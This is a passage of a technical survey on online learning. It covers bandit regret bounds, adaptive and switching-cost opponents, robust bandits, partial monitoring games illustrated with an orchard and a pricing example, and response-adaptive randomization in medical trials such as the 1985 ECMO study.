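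p(a) = 1/(η² (L̃(a) + c)²)

where c is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. An arm that falls behind thus loses probability much more slowly than under Exp3.

A rough calculation shows why this suits random losses. After t rounds, the total loss of an arm with gap Δ is about Δt higher than the best arm's. If η is about 1/√t, the probability of choosing that arm is about 1/(Δ²t), so it adds about 1/(Δt) to the regret in that round. Over T rounds this adds up to about (ln T)/Δ.

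The calculation ignores chance, but the proof is nearly as short. Leaving out smaller terms, the regret of Tsallis-INF on any table satisfies

R(T) ≤ C Σₜ Σₐ √(qₜ(a)/t)

where C is a constant, qₜ(a) is the average probability of arm a in round t, and the inner sum leaves out the best arm. For arbitrary losses, the square roots of K probabilities add up to at most √K, and the sum of 1/√t is at most 2√T, so the regret is at most 2C√(KT). This removes the logarithm from Exp3's bound.

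For random losses, the regret is also exactly Σₜ Σₐ Δ(a) qₜ(a). Write R as 2R − R, use the inequality for 2R and the exact formula for the R that is subtracted, and each arm contributes at most

2C√(qₜ(a)/t) − Δ(a) qₜ(a) ≤ C²/(Δ(a) t)

in round t, whatever qₜ(a) is. The sum over all rounds is of order Σₐ (ln T)/Δ(a). The algorithm never tests whether the losses are random. The argument needs a single best arm, but Zhang reports that Shinji Ito removed this condition in 2021.

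Regret bounds can also be improved when the best arm rarely fails. A *small-loss* bound replaces T with L⋆, the best arm's total loss. If the best of three treatments fails on only 1,000 of a million machines, this reduces √(KT) = 1,732 to √(KL⋆) = 55. Zhang found an efficient algorithm that, without knowing L⋆, has regret of order √(KL⋆) + K on arbitrary losses and logarithmic regret on random losses with a single best arm. Previous algorithms that worked without knowing L⋆ had an extra logarithmic factor in one of these bounds or the other.

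Tsallis-INF does not achieve this because its analysis counts √p for a loss on an arm played with probability p, while the learner's expected loss is only p. At p = 0.0001, √p is 100 times too large. Zhang's algorithm starts from the same probabilities but moves some weight from rare arms to common ones, and sometimes does not play the rarest arms at all. It also adds a small number to the denominator of each importance weight, which makes the estimates slightly too low but prevents extreme values. It sets the learning rate from the losses so far rather than the number of rounds, so a learner that has had few failures keeps adapting quickly.

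### When the best arm changes

All these guarantees compare the learner with one fixed arm. In the earlier example where treatment 1 suddenly gets worse halfway through, a player who switched to treatment 2 at the right moment would have had 50 fewer failures than the best fixed choice.

No learner can match a player who foresees every outcome, but the technicians can do nearly as well as a player who rarely switches arms. They can restart Exp3 every B rounds. In each block, its regret against the best arm for that block is at most √(2KB ln K), and a block in which the best arm changes adds at most B. If the best arm changes once in a million alerts and B = 12,000, the total is at most about 35,000 extra failures, or 3.5% of the alerts. For 1,000 alerts, the method gives no useful guarantee.

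### Opponents that react

So far the opponent had to fill in the table before play. An opponent that watches the learner and sets each round's losses accordingly can force more regret. Dani and Hayes (2006), in *How to Beat the Adaptive Multi-Armed Bandit*, calculate how much more in the smallest case, two arms and two rounds. An opponent that commits in advance can force an expected regret of 1/2, and one that reacts can force 2/3. Under full information, reacting does not increase the regret the opponent can force.

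Exp3's proof still shows that the expected regret against any particular arm is of order √T. But the best arm now depends on the learner's random choices, and the opponent can make different arms best in different runs. Dani and Hayes constructed losses for which Exp3's expected regret against the best arm of each run is at least of order T^(2/3), which refuted an earlier claim by Exp3's inventors. They trace the problem to the noisy estimates for rarely played arms. Their algorithm sets a minimum probability for each arm and lowers it only as evidence against the arm accumulates. Its regret is of order √(KT ln K) with high probability, even if the opponent reacts.

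These results still measure regret in the usual way, against the losses that the learner's own choices caused. In the weekly service, that comparison made the cheap patch look better than the overhaul.

*Policy regret* asks what would have happened if the learner had played the other arm from the start. If fₜ gives the loss in round t as a function of all the choices so far, policy regret is

Σₜ fₜ(A(1), …, A(t)) − minₐ Σₜ fₜ(a, …, a)

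The average weekly loss was 0.55 for always patching and 0.3 for always overhauling, so patching for 1,000 weeks has a policy regret of 250.

No algorithm can guarantee low policy regret against an opponent that can react in any way. Suppose one of two treatments corrodes the machine so badly that every later repair fails, and the technicians don't know which. However they choose the first treatment, in at least one of the two possible cases they pick the corrosive one with probability at least one half. Their expected policy regret in that case is about T/2 or more, because the harmless treatment would have had no failures. *Online Learning with Switching Costs and Other Adaptive Adversaries* (Cesa-Bianchi, Dekel and Shamir, 2013) therefore studies opponents with limited powers. The table shows how the best possible policy regret grows with T, up to logarithmic factors.

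| Opponent | Full information | Bandit feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Losses set in advance | √T | √T |
| Losses set in advance, plus a cost of 1 for each change of arm | √T | T^(2/3) |
| Losses depend on a fixed number of recent choices, at least the last two | T^(2/3) | T^(2/3) |
| Losses depend on all past choices | T | T |

### The cost of changing arms

Technicians who change treatments may have to refit their tools or order other parts, so the second row of the table applies to them. With three arms and no cost for each change, bandit feedback raises the regret only by a constant factor, but adding that cost raises the power of T in the regret.

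The learner can reach T^(2/3) by playing in blocks. It runs Exp3 with a whole block of B rounds as one move, so it changes arms at most T/B times. Because a block's loss can be as large as B, the regret is at most

√(2KTB ln K) + T/B

which is of order T^(2/3) when B is about T^(1/3). For three treatments and a million alerts, the best block length is about 85, and the bound is about 35,000, compared with 2,600 when changes are free.

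Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues proved that no learner can do much better. In their construction, the loss of arm 1 follows a random walk whose steps have a standard deviation of 1. The loss of arm 2 follows the same walk, shifted up or down by T^(−1/3). A learner that stays on one arm sees only a random walk, so it learns about the shift only when it changes arms. The change in loss it then observes combines the shift with one random step. With a million rounds, the shift is 0.01, and the learner needs about 1/0.01² = 10,000 changes to detect it, which adds 10,000 to its loss. If it makes far fewer, it cannot tell which arm is better and loses on the order of 0.01 per round, or about 10,000 in total.

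Under full information, the learner sees both walks and can immediately identify the shift. The lower bound is T^(2/3)/40, and the construction lets the overall level of the losses drift outside the range from 0 to 1. The losses of the two arms never differ by more than 2, including the penalty for switching arms.

The random walk is essential to the argument. If each arm's losses are independent draws from a fixed distribution, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues show that the learner needs to change arms only on the order of log log T times to achieve worst-case regret of order √(T log log log T), almost the same as when changing arms carries no penalty.

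### Robust bandits

Assuming that each arm's losses follow a fixed distribution may be unrealistic, while allowing arbitrary losses may be too pessimistic. For example, treatment A might fail on 10% to 40% of machines, depending on a supplier's unannounced changes, and treatment B on 25% to 30%. In a *robust bandit*, each arm has a set of possible distributions, also called a *credal set*, and in every round an opponent may pick any distribution from the chosen arm's set. An older name for the problem is "imprecise bandits". The learner starts with a list of hypotheses, each assigning a set to every arm, and knows only that one of them is true.

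Regret here compares the learner with the arm whose worst case is best, which in the example is treatment B, with a failure rate of 30%. This is a modest standard, because technicians who always use B have no regret even if treatment A fails on only 10% of machines throughout. They may then have three times as many failures as necessary.

With finitely many arms, Exp3 is enough. It does nearly as well as the best arm on the actual losses, and that arm's expected loss is no higher than its worst case. Research has therefore concentrated on problems with infinitely many arms. In *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, Appel and Kosoy (2025) determined which of these problems a learner can solve with regret of order at most T^(1−c) for some c > 0, but they did not study how much computation this takes.

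Kosoy and Pathak (2026) take up that question in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*. For example, the arms might be the settings of a repair tool, and the outcome a list of measurements, such as downtime and parts used. Each hypothesis consists of linear equations that connect the settings to the average outcome without determining it completely. The equations may fix the sum of downtime and parts used, while the opponent chooses the split. If settings and outcomes each range over a ball, and the solutions of the equations do more than touch the edge of the outcome ball, a polynomial-time algorithm has regret of order √T, up to logarithmic factors. No algorithm can improve on √T, because ordinary linear bandits are a special case.

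The algorithm keeps an ellipsoid that records the combinations of setting and average outcome it has seen. It picks the setting with the best worst case, discounting outcomes that are far from this record. It then repeats this setting until the average outcome strays too far from the record, enlarges the ellipsoid and picks again. Each enlargement at least doubles a measure of the ellipsoid's size, so there can be only about log T enlargements. If λ is the weight on distance from the record, each stretch between enlargements adds about λ to the regret and each round adds about 1/λ. The total, λ log T + T/λ, is of order √T when λ = √T. Kosoy and Pathak first proved a rate of T^(2/3) using stretches of fixed length, and OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra, working from their notes, improved it to √T.

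In a post with the same title, Pathak (2026) explains that the two hope to contribute to the alignment of superintelligent AI, which they think will require learning algorithms that are provably efficient in environments too complex for the learner to model fully.

Most small extensions of this class are *NP-hard*, meaning that a fast algorithm for them would give fast algorithms for many other problems for which none is known. The problem becomes NP-hard if the outcomes range over a simplex (the higher-dimensional version of a triangle) instead of a ball, if the settings range over a general polytope (a shape with flat faces), or if the equations contain products of the setting, the outcome and the unknown parameters. In these cases, even a learner that knew the true hypothesis would have no known fast way to find the best setting. Kosoy and Pathak also constructed a problem in which finding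 the best setting is easy once the hypothesis is known, but learning is still computationally hard.

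## Feedback that shows more or less than the chosen loss

So far, the learner has seen either the loss of its chosen action or the losses of all actions. Many problems fit neither case. A shop that sells something for $2 does not find out whether the customer would have paid $3, and a technician who relies on a diagnostic test may never discover what was wrong with the machine. *Partial monitoring* is the general theory of such problems. It defines the loss of an action separately from what the learner sees afterwards.

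### Losses and signals

A partial monitoring game has two tables, both with a row for each action and a column for each possible *outcome*. One table contains losses and the other contains *signals*. The learner knows both tables. An opponent fixes the outcome of every round before play begins. In each round, the learner picks a row, incurs the loss for that row and the current outcome, and sees only the corresponding signal.

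Suppose the technicians have two treatments, so that there are four possible outcomes for each machine. A bandit game and a full-information game then share one loss table and differ only in their signals:

| | Both work | Only 1 fails | Only 2 fails | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of treatment 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Loss of treatment 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Bandit signal, treatment 1 | worked | failed | worked | failed |
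| Bandit signal, treatment 2 | worked | worked | failed | failed |
| Full-information signal, treatment 1 | A | B | C | D |
| Full-information signal, treatment 2 | A | B | C | D |

The learner's information depends only on which outcomes in a row share a signal, so the names of the signals are arbitrary. In the bandit game, "worked" after treatment 1 leaves two outcomes possible, whereas each letter in the full-information game identifies the outcome.

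The tables grow quickly, since K treatments that each work or fail need 2ᴷ columns. *Linear Partial Monitoring for Sequential Decision Making* (Kirschner, Lattimore and Krause, 2023) avoids this by describing the unknown situation with a short list of numbers, such as the K mean losses. Each action then reveals some noisy combination of these numbers.

### Four games in an orchard

In a game with finitely many actions and outcomes, the best possible worst-case regret can only be 0 or of order √T, T^(2/3) or T. *Toward a Classification of Finite Partial-Monitoring Games* (Antos, Bartók and colleagues, 2011) calls these four classes trivial, easy, hard and hopeless. In one of its examples, an orchard can either sell an apple or taste it. The orchard loses 1 if it sells a rotten apple or tastes a healthy one, because nobody will buy an apple that has been tasted. The table adds three more actions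 so that the same orchard can provide an example of every class.

| Action | Loss if rotten | Loss if healthy | Signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sell | 1 | 0 | none |
| Taste | 0 | 1 | rotten or healthy |
| Discard untasted | 0 | 1 | none |
| Send to a laboratory | 1 | 1 | rotten or healthy |
| Sell for cider | 0 | 0 | none |

| Available actions | Class | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|
| Sell, taste, sell for cider | trivial | 0 |
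| Sell, taste | easy | √T |
| Sell, discard, laboratory | hard | T^(2/3) |
| Sell, discard | hopeless | T |

**Trivial.** Selling for cider never causes a loss, so the orchard can sell every apple that way and needs no information. Antos and colleagues prove that the worst-case regret is zero exactly when some action has the lowest loss, or ties for it, in every column.

**Easy.** The orchard should sell if fewer than half of its apples are rotten and taste otherwise. Suppose the rotten share is ½ − ε. Tasting an apple then has an expected loss 2ε higher than selling it. It takes on the order of 1/ε² tastings to learn that the share is below one half, which adds about 1/ε to the regret. As in a bandit problem, the worst ε is therefore about 1/√T and the regret is of order √T, even though the orchard never sees the loss from an apple it sells.

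**Hard.** Now neither selling nor discarding reveals anything. A laboratory test does, but it destroys the apple and always causes a loss of 1. When about half the apples are rotten, selling and discarding lose about ½ each, so every test adds about ½ to the regret, however small ε is. The 1/ε² tests now add about 1/ε² to the regret, whereas making the wrong choice for every apple adds about εT. The two are equal when ε is about T^(−1/3), which gives a regret of order T^(2/3), or 10,000 instead of 1,000 for a million apples. The same rate appeared with switching costs, where each piece of information also added a fixed amount to the regret. Antos and colleagues describe this game, *label-efficient prediction*, using a spam filter that can ask the user for the correct label, with each request counted as a mistake.

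The game is **hopeless** without the laboratory, because selling and discarding give the same signal whether the apple is rotten or healthy. If every apple is rotten, an orchard that sells a share q of its T apples has a regret of qT. If every apple is healthy, its regret is (1 − q)T. Since the orchard sees the same signals in both cases, q is the same, and the regret is at least T/2 in one of them.

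### Local and global observability

The orchard never needed to estimate the loss of every action, because a choice between two actions depends only on the difference between their losses. To estimate the difference between actions a and b, the learner needs a number f(c, s) for each action c and signal s, such that for every outcome x

Σ_c f(c, signal of c under x) = loss of a under x − loss of b under x

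If such numbers exist, the learner can play each action c often enough, average the numbers that go with its signals, and add the averages. In the easy game, selling loses 1 more than tasting if the apple is rotten and 1 less if it is healthy. The learner therefore counts +1 for each rotten apple it tastes and −1 for each healthy one, and ignores the apples it sells. In the hopeless game, both outcomes give the same signals, so the left side is the same for both. The right side is 1 for one outcome and −1 for the other, so no choice of f works.

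Only some pairs of actions need this comparison. Each action has a region, possibly empty, of outcome shares for which its average loss is lowest. Two actions are *neighbours* if their regions meet along a border, where the two tie for best. Selling and discarding are neighbours, and their border is the point where half the apples are rotten. The laboratory's region is empty, since it is never the best action.

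- A game is *globally observable* if the numbers f exist for every pair of neighbours, using signals from any of the actions.
- It is *locally observable* if they exist even when, for each pair, the learner may use only the two neighbours themselves and other actions that tie with them all along their border.

Lattimore and Szepesvári (2019), in *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Minimax Regret in Partial Monitoring*, state the complete classification. A game with no neighbouring actions is trivial. Of the rest, locally observable games are easy, games that are only globally observable are hard, and all others are hopeless.

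The orchard's calculations carry over to the general case. In a locally observable game, the informative actions near a border are almost optimal, so each observation adds less regret as the comparison becomes harder. If the learner has to use some other action to get the information, each observation adds a fixed amount of regret. If a game is not globally observable, two different mixtures of outcomes can produce identical signals for every action even though a different action is best for each mixture.

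### A price nobody should charge

It is not always obvious which actions provide the information. Kirschner and colleagues give the example of a seller who offers a product for $1, $2 or $3 and learns only whether the customer buys. If the customer buys, the seller's loss is the extra money the customer would have paid, and otherwise it is $2.

| Price | Limit $1 | Limit $2 | Limit $3 |
|---|---|---|---|
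| $1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| $2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| $3 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Suppose half the customers would pay at most $1 and the other half up to $3. The average loss is then $1 at a price of $1 or $3, and $1.50 at a price of $2. If the shares are close to these, the seller has to estimate the loss at $1 minus the loss at $3 to learn which price is better. This difference is −2, −1 and 2 for customers with limits of $1, $2 and $3, so she needs the share of each kind. At $1 everyone buys, so she learns nothing. At $3 she learns the share of customers with a $3 limit, but cannot tell the other two kinds apart. Only a price of $2 separates them, and it loses on average 50 cents more per customer than $1 or $3. The game is globally but not locally observable, so it is hard.

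The worst case may be far from the seller's actual customers. If half of them have a limit of $2 and the rest are evenly split, then $2 is the best price, and charging it also gives the seller the missing information. *An adaptive algorithm for finite stochastic partial monitoring* (Bartók, Zolghadr and Szepesvári, 2012) presents an algorithm for random outcomes that benefits from such cases. It estimates the loss differences between neighbours, drops actions that are clearly worse, and limits how often it plays an action just to gain information. Up to logarithmic factors, it has the best worst-case rate in both easy and hard games. In a hard game, its regret grows only like √T if the distribution of outcomes stays away from the troublesome borders, and it achieves this without advance knowledge of the distribution's position.

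How the learner counts losses can also decide the class. *On the Minimax Regret in Online Ranking with Top-k Feedback* (Zhang and Tewari, 2023) considers a program that ranks m items and then learns which of the top k were relevant. If the loss is the number of pairs in the wrong order, the rate is T^(2/3) for every k up to m − 2, and √T only when k is m − 1 or m. With ten items, the program has to see the relevance of at least nine to get √T. If the program counts only how many relevant items are in the first n places, the rate is √T even when k is 1. The order within those places does not affect the loss, so the program can move any item in them to the top to check it.

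### Algorithms for hard games

Several standard algorithms fail when only a poor action provides information. Thompson sampling plays each action with the probability that it is the best. Sending an apple to the laboratory is never the best action, so an orchard that used Thompson sampling would never test an apple, and its regret could grow linearly. Optimistic rules such as UCB1 have the same weakness.

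Kirschner and colleagues use *information-directed sampling* instead. In each round the learner estimates how much regret each action might add and how much information it would provide, and then chooses the probabilities that minimize

(expected regret)² / (expected information)

Suppose the orchard currently prefers selling, but selling could be worse than discarding by as much as δ. A test adds about ½ to the regret. If the orchard tests with probability p and otherwise sells, the ratio is proportional to

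((1 − p)δ + p/2)² / p

which is smallest at p = δ/(½ − δ). The orchard therefore tests 25% of its apples when δ is 0.1 and 2% when δ is 0.01. After n tests, δ is about 1/√n, so n grows at a rate of about 1/√n per apple. That makes n of order T^(2/3), the right number for a hard game. Kirschner and colleagues prove that this one rule has nearly the best worst-case rate in every game of their kind with finitely many actions.

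The constants are less satisfactory than the rates. For easy games in which every action is the single best one somewhere, Lattimore and Szepesvári bound the regret by

K^(3/2) (d + 1) √(8T ln K)

where d is the number of outcomes. Earlier bounds contained a constant that could be arbitrarily large even for fixed K and d. For selling or tasting a million apples, the new bound is about 20,000, or 2% of the apples, whereas √T is 1,000. In general, nobody knows how the best possible regret depends on the two tables.

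### When the true condition stays unknown

Even a choice between two actions can be hopeless in diagnosis problems. Suppose technicians can diagnose a machine by looking at it or by also scanning it. A wrong diagnosis has a loss of 1, the scan adds a loss of 0.05, and looking adds none. The technicians never learn the true fault. The diagnoses from the look and the scan disagree on 10% of machines.

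If the scan is right whenever it and the look disagree, it prevents a wrong diagnosis on 10% of machines, so it is worth its price. If the look is right, the scan causes those mistakes and costs money as well. Never scanning gives a regret of 0.05 per machine in the first case, and always scanning gives a regret of 0.15 per machine in the second. The best compromise is to scan one machine in four, which gives a regret of 0.0375 per machine in both cases, equivalent to about 37 wrong diagnoses per 1,000 machines. This does not improve with experience, because the records are identical in the two cases.

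However, the rate of disagreement gives an upper bound on the scan's benefit. The scan can correct the look only where the two disagree, so it can prevent a wrong diagnosis on at most 10% of machines. If the scan cost 0.12, the technicians could reject it without knowing any machine's true fault.

A condition called *weak dominance* extends this idea to a sequence of tests, each more expensive than the last, where running one test also shows the results of the earlier ones. Let test i be the one with the lowest total of errors and cost. Weak dominance holds if, for every later test j,

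extra cost of j over i > share of machines on which i and j disagree

The technicians can then choose the first test that satisfies this inequality against all later ones. The best test satisfies it by assumption. No earlier test does, because moving on to the best test prevents errors worth at least its extra cost, and it can prevent an error only when the two tests disagree. The technicians can observe how often the tests disagree, so they can learn which test is best. On any one problem where the inequality holds with some margin, a number of comparisons proportional to ln T is enough, with a constant that grows as the margin shrinks.

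The data cannot show whether the condition holds. When the scan adds 0.05 to the loss, the condition holds if the scan is right about the machines on which it and the look disagree, and fails if the look is right. The technicians therefore need some other reason to trust the condition. For example, they may know from the tests' design that a later test is never wrong where an earlier one is right.

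### Side observations

Sometimes playing one arm also reveals the losses of others. If two treatments differ only in dose, the result of one may show how the other would have done. Kirschner and colleagues describe this feedback as a graph, with an arrow from arm a to arm b if playing a reveals the loss of b. The graph represents a bandit problem if its only arrows go from each arm to itself, and full information if it has every possible arrow.

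The proof for Exp3 in the previous section shows what the arrows are worth. Suppose the learner divides each loss it sees by the probability of seeing it, which may now be larger than the probability of playing that arm. The number K in the regret bound then becomes an average of

Σₐ p(a) / (probability of seeing the loss of a)

If the arms fall into M families and each play reveals the losses of the whole family, the probability of seeing an arm's loss is the probability of playing any arm in its family. Each family then adds 1 to the sum, so the regret bound falls from √(2KT ln K) to √(2MT ln K). With 12 treatments in three families and 1,000 alerts, the bound is 122 instead of 244.

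In the "cops and robbers" game, the learner sees every loss except that of the action it chose. Lattimore and Szepesvári prove that it can still keep its regret to at most √(2T ln K), twice the best general bound for full information. They also lower the bound for ordinary bandits with arbitrary losses to √(2KT). With 100 arms and 1,000 rounds, the bound is 96 for cops and robbers and 447 for ordinary bandits. Their argument shows that learners with these guarantees exist but does not construct them.

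The links help less when the learner must play poor arms to use them. If it can see a promising arm's loss only by playing a clearly inferior arm, the game can be hard, as in the orchard with the laboratory.

### Paid observations and costly features

A learner may also be able to buy observations. Suppose the technicians see the result of the treatment they use and can pay c per test to try another treatment on a bench. Trying an inferior treatment on a real machine adds its gap to the regret, so the bench is the better way to learn about treatments with gaps above c.

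By the Lai–Robbins argument, the learner needs the same number of observations wherever they come from: 35.5 per unit of ln T for treatment 2 and 4.5 for treatment 3. If each bench observation adds a loss of 0.05, making all 40 on the bench gives a regret of 2.0 per unit of ln T, compared with 4.9 without a bench. For 1,000 alerts, the regret is 14 instead of 34. The worst-case regret still grows as √(KT), because the hardest gap, √(K/T), drops below any fixed loss per bench observation as T grows.

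If the learner has to pay even to see its own loss, the problem becomes hard. Suppose the orchard sells or discards each apple and can also pay c to have it examined without damage. Examination always adds to the cost, so the informative actions are never the best ones. The classification by Antos and colleagues then gives a rate of T^(2/3) for any c above zero. With n examinations, the orchard pays cn and risks a loss of about T/√n from a wrong decision. These are equal at n = (T/c)^(2/3), which gives a total of order c^(1/3) T^(2/3). With a million apples and a price of 0.05, that is about 3,700, compared with 1,000 for √T.

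In other problems, the learner pays for information about the case before it acts. The program that forwards fault reports might be able to buy a temperature reading, a vibration reading, both or neither. Suppose it learns the correct department after each report, and its loss includes the price of the readings and never exceeds 1. It can then compute the loss of every rule that uses exactly the readings it bought. The four sets of readings correspond to the families of arms, and with N rules the regret is at most √(2 × 4 × T ln N). For 1,000 rules and 10,000 reports, this bound is about 740, twice the bound when all readings are free.

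With d optional readings, there are 2ᵈ possible sets, and the bound grows with the square root of that number, so ten readings raise it by a factor of 32. If the program also has to pay to see the correct department, the rate goes up to T^(2/3), as it did for the orchard.

### Asking for the best action

An expert could also help by naming the best action for the current round. Bacchiocchi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Armed Bandits With Best-Action Queries*, study a learner that can ask for this in at most q rounds. Their example is a platform that moderates posts with a program and can send only a few of them to human reviewers. The table omits the number of arms and logarithmic factors.

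| What the learner sees after each round | Best possible regret | q = 10,000, T = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Every loss | min(T/q, √(T − q)) | 100 |
| Chosen loss, independent arms | min(T/q, √(T − q)) | 100 |
| Chosen loss, correlated arms | √(T − q) | 995 |

Queries reduce regret directly, because the best action for one round can beat the best fixed arm. If the three treatments' outcomes are independent, an expert who names a working treatment whenever one exists lowers the failure rate from 20% to 3%, so each query prevents 0.17 failures on average. Two hundred queries prevent 34 failures, which equals the regret that the Lai–Robbins formula gives for 1,000 alerts.

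This saving is large when outcomes vary a lot, which is also when arms are hard to tell apart. When outcomes vary little, a rule whose margins shrink with the variance has low regret anyway. The algorithm by Bacchiocchi and colleagues therefore uses all its queries at the start, discards the results, and runs such a rule for the remaining rounds.

Their example with correlated arms removes both benefits. In each round, a coin toss decides which of two arms wins. The winner's loss has the same distribution whichever arm is better overall, and the arms differ only in how badly they do when they lose. A query reveals the winner, so the learner never sees the loser's loss, which it needs to identify the better arm. A full-information learner can identify the better arm because it sees both losses. The winner's lead can also be so small that the query barely reduces the learner's loss.

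### One acceptable answer at a time

A photograph of a dog and a cat has two acceptable labels, but the record may contain only one. In *Partial Feedback Online Learning*, Shao, Fang and colleagues (2026) study a learner that picks a label and then sees one acceptable label, but is not told whether its own was acceptable. This gives the learner less information about its own choice than right-or-wrong feedback does, but always shows it a label it could have used.

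Shao and colleagues first assume that a label is acceptable if at least one rule in a hidden set produces it. For example, three such rules might give the largest animal, the nearest one and the one closest to the centre. The learner knows a larger list of candidate rules, and its goal is to do as well as the best one.

The usual method of eliminating every rule that disagrees with the revealed label does not work here, but the learner can eliminate sets of rules. Suppose one candidate rule always answers 0 and the other always answers 1. If the learner sees a 0, the second rule may still be acceptable, because the hidden set may contain both rules. But the set containing only the second rule could not have produced a 0. The two remaining sets both contain the first rule, so answering 0 is safe from then on.

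This method bounds the number of mistakes regardless of the number of rounds. With n candidate rules and two labels, a deterministic learner can keep its mistakes to at most n. With more labels, Shao and colleagues prove a much larger bound, which is 637 for ten rules. If only one label were right and the learner saw it each time, the bound for ten rules would be 3.

For a list of rules of any size, even an infinite one, the best possible worst-case regret of a deterministic learner equals the largest number of mistakes that an opponent can force in T rounds while some hidden set remains consistent with every label the opponent revealed. The opponent does not have to settle on a hidden set until the end. In one example, each rule is a sine wave shifted by an unknown amount. A learner that sees the only correct answer has at most two rules left after one round, but with partial answers an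 opponent can make a deterministic learner wrong in at least half the rounds.

Shao and colleagues show that without the assumption about the hidden set, regret can grow linearly even with two candidate rules. For example, suppose the two rules never agree and the same one always gives an acceptable label. In every round the opponent reveals another acceptable label, drawn at random from a long list, that neither rule would have given. These labels don't show which rule is the good one, so the learner is in the same position as an orchard without a laboratory.

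### Beyond the four rates

In a hopeless game, it may be unfair to compare the learner with the best action in hindsight. Aldo Rustichini, who introduced partial monitoring in 1999, instead compared the learner with someone who knows only how often each action produces each signal and prepares for the worst outcomes consistent with that knowledge. In the orchard with no signals, the best that person can do is toss a coin for each apple, and a learner that does the same has no regret. Lattimore (2022) reports in *Minimax Regret for Partial Monitoring* that this regret is at most order T^(2/3) in any finite game.

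Some researchers had wondered whether the rates would again be only 0, √T and T^(2/3). Lattimore constructed a game with a rate of T^(4/7), up to factors that grow more slowly than any power of T. The learner in that game can play well if it knows the sign of either of two quantities, and measuring one adds less loss than measuring the other. He conjectures that the possible exponents are 0, ½ and the sequence 2/3, 4/7, 8/15 and so on, which approaches ½.

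The four rates can also fail under the usual definition of regret if there are infinitely many outcomes. For every exponent between ½ and 1, Lattimore found a game with finitely many actions whose regret grows at that rate, again up to slower factors. He also proved a formula that covers all games with finitely many actions. Let λ be the smallest power for which

(expected regret in one round)^λ / (information gained in that round)

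stays bounded, even against the least favorable beliefs about the opponent, when the learner chooses its probabilities well. The exponent of T is then 1 − 1/λ.

In the orchard, when selling and tasting differ by δ, a tasting adds about δ to the regret and gives information of order δ². The ratio stays bounded for λ = 2, so the regret is of order √T. With the laboratory, the orchard can keep its regret near δ only if it tests a share δ of the apples. The information is then of order δ³, which requires λ = 3 and gives regret of order T^(2/3).

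All of this requires finitely many actions. A seller who can charge any price between $1 and $3 has infinitely many, so Lattimore's formula does not apply to her. Some special cases, including linear bandits, are well understood, but in 2022 no theorem gave the rate for every game with infinitely many actions. Lattimore notes that other researchers had bounds suited to large sets of actions, but these covered only random outcomes with bandit feedback, and the lower bound does not apply to the expected regret. Lattimore and Szepesvári's main tool is a theorem that, with finitely many actions, the worst-case regret equals the regret against the least favorable prior when the learner knows that prior. They left open whether it extends to infinite sets of actions.

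## Where decisions are costly and only their outcome is seen

Read and Žliobaitė argue for learning after every alert because treatments and failures are expensive. High costs alone do not favor one algorithm over another. If a failed repair costs $500 instead of $5, every learner's regret grows a hundredfold and the ranking stays the same. But high costs can justify the effort of running a learning algorithm at all. UCB1 avoids about 88 of the 133 extra failures that random choice causes in 1,000 alerts, which saves $44,000 at $500 per failure but only $440 at $5.

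A planned trial is a stronger baseline than random choice. Suppose the technicians try each treatment on 50 machines and then always use the one that did best. By a normal approximation, they have a 12% chance of wrongly settling on treatment 2. Their regret over 1,000 alerts is about 30, compared with about 45 for UCB1. Over 100,000 alerts, their regret is about 1,240, compared with about 240 for UCB1, because a wrong choice adds regret with every further alert. Continued learning therefore helps mainly when many cases lie ahead or nobody knows how many, and outcomes must arrive soon enough to influence later choices.

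### Equal and adaptive allocation in medical trials

Failures are most serious in medical trials, but these trials enroll a limited number of patients, and the outcomes may take months. Most trials assign patients to treatments with fixed probabilities, usually equal ones. Under *response-adaptive randomization*, the probabilities shift during the trial towards the treatment that has done better so far. Thompson sampling is the oldest rule of this kind. Robertson, Lee and colleagues (2023) note in *Response-adaptive randomization in clinical trials* that Thompson sampling has become very popular in machine learning, while adaptive randomization remains rare in trials. They quote a statistician who advises "Just Say No" to anyone planning a comparative trial with adaptive randomization.

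The main objection concerns *power*, the probability that a trial detects a real difference between treatments. Doctors need that answer to treat everyone outside the trial. Suppose a trial compares treatments 1 and 2 on 1,000 cases and declares treatment 1 better only if the observed failure rates differ by at least 1.96 standard errors. The squared standard error is

0.2 × 0.8/N(1) + 0.3 × 0.7/N(2)

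so a small group on either side makes the comparison unreliable.

| Cases on treatments 1 and 2 | Standard error | Power | Expected failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 and 500 | 0.027 | 96% | 250 |
| 900 and 100 | 0.048 | 55% | 210 |

The uneven split prevents 40 failures, but the trial fails to detect the difference almost half the time. A learner with logarithmic regret makes the split more uneven as the trial grows, so additional patients add little statistical power.

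Unequal groups can give more power than equal ones. Power is highest when each group's size is proportional to the standard deviation of its outcomes, √(μ(a)(1 − μ(a))), because noisier outcomes need more data. For treatments 1 and 2, this puts 53% of the cases on the worse treatment. The worse treatment gets more cases whenever the two success probabilities add up to more than 1, and Robertson and colleagues consider this an ethical problem.

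A compromise is to look for the split with the fewest failures among all those with the same power. One more case on treatment a adds μ(a) expected failures and lowers the squared standard error by about μ(a)(1 − μ(a))/N(a)². At the best split, the ratio of these two numbers is the same for both treatments. The factor μ(a) cancels, which leaves

N(a) proportional to √(1 − μ(a))

The shares are 51.7% for treatment 1 and 48.3% for treatment 2. A designer who insists on keeping statistical power therefore ends up with nearly equal groups, whereas a learner that minimizes regret would eventually give nearly every case to treatment 1.

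### The ECMO trial of 1985

Extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO) uses a machine outside the body to do the work of the heart and lungs. In 1985, Robert Bartlett's team at the University of Michigan tested it on newborns with respiratory failure, using a *randomized play-the-winner* rule. An urn starts with one ball for each treatment. For each new patient, the doctors draw a ball, give the treatment it stands for and put the ball back. If the patient survives, they add a ball for the same treatment. Otherwise, they add one for the other treatment.

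One infant received conventional treatment and died. Eleven received ECMO, and all of them survived.

An allocation this lopsided was not unusual. Suppose ECMO always works and conventional treatment never does. Every outcome then adds an ECMO ball, so after n patients only one of the n + 2 balls is for conventional treatment. Of 12 patients, the expected number who get conventional treatment is 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/13, or about 2.2. The probability that at most one patient gets it is 32%.

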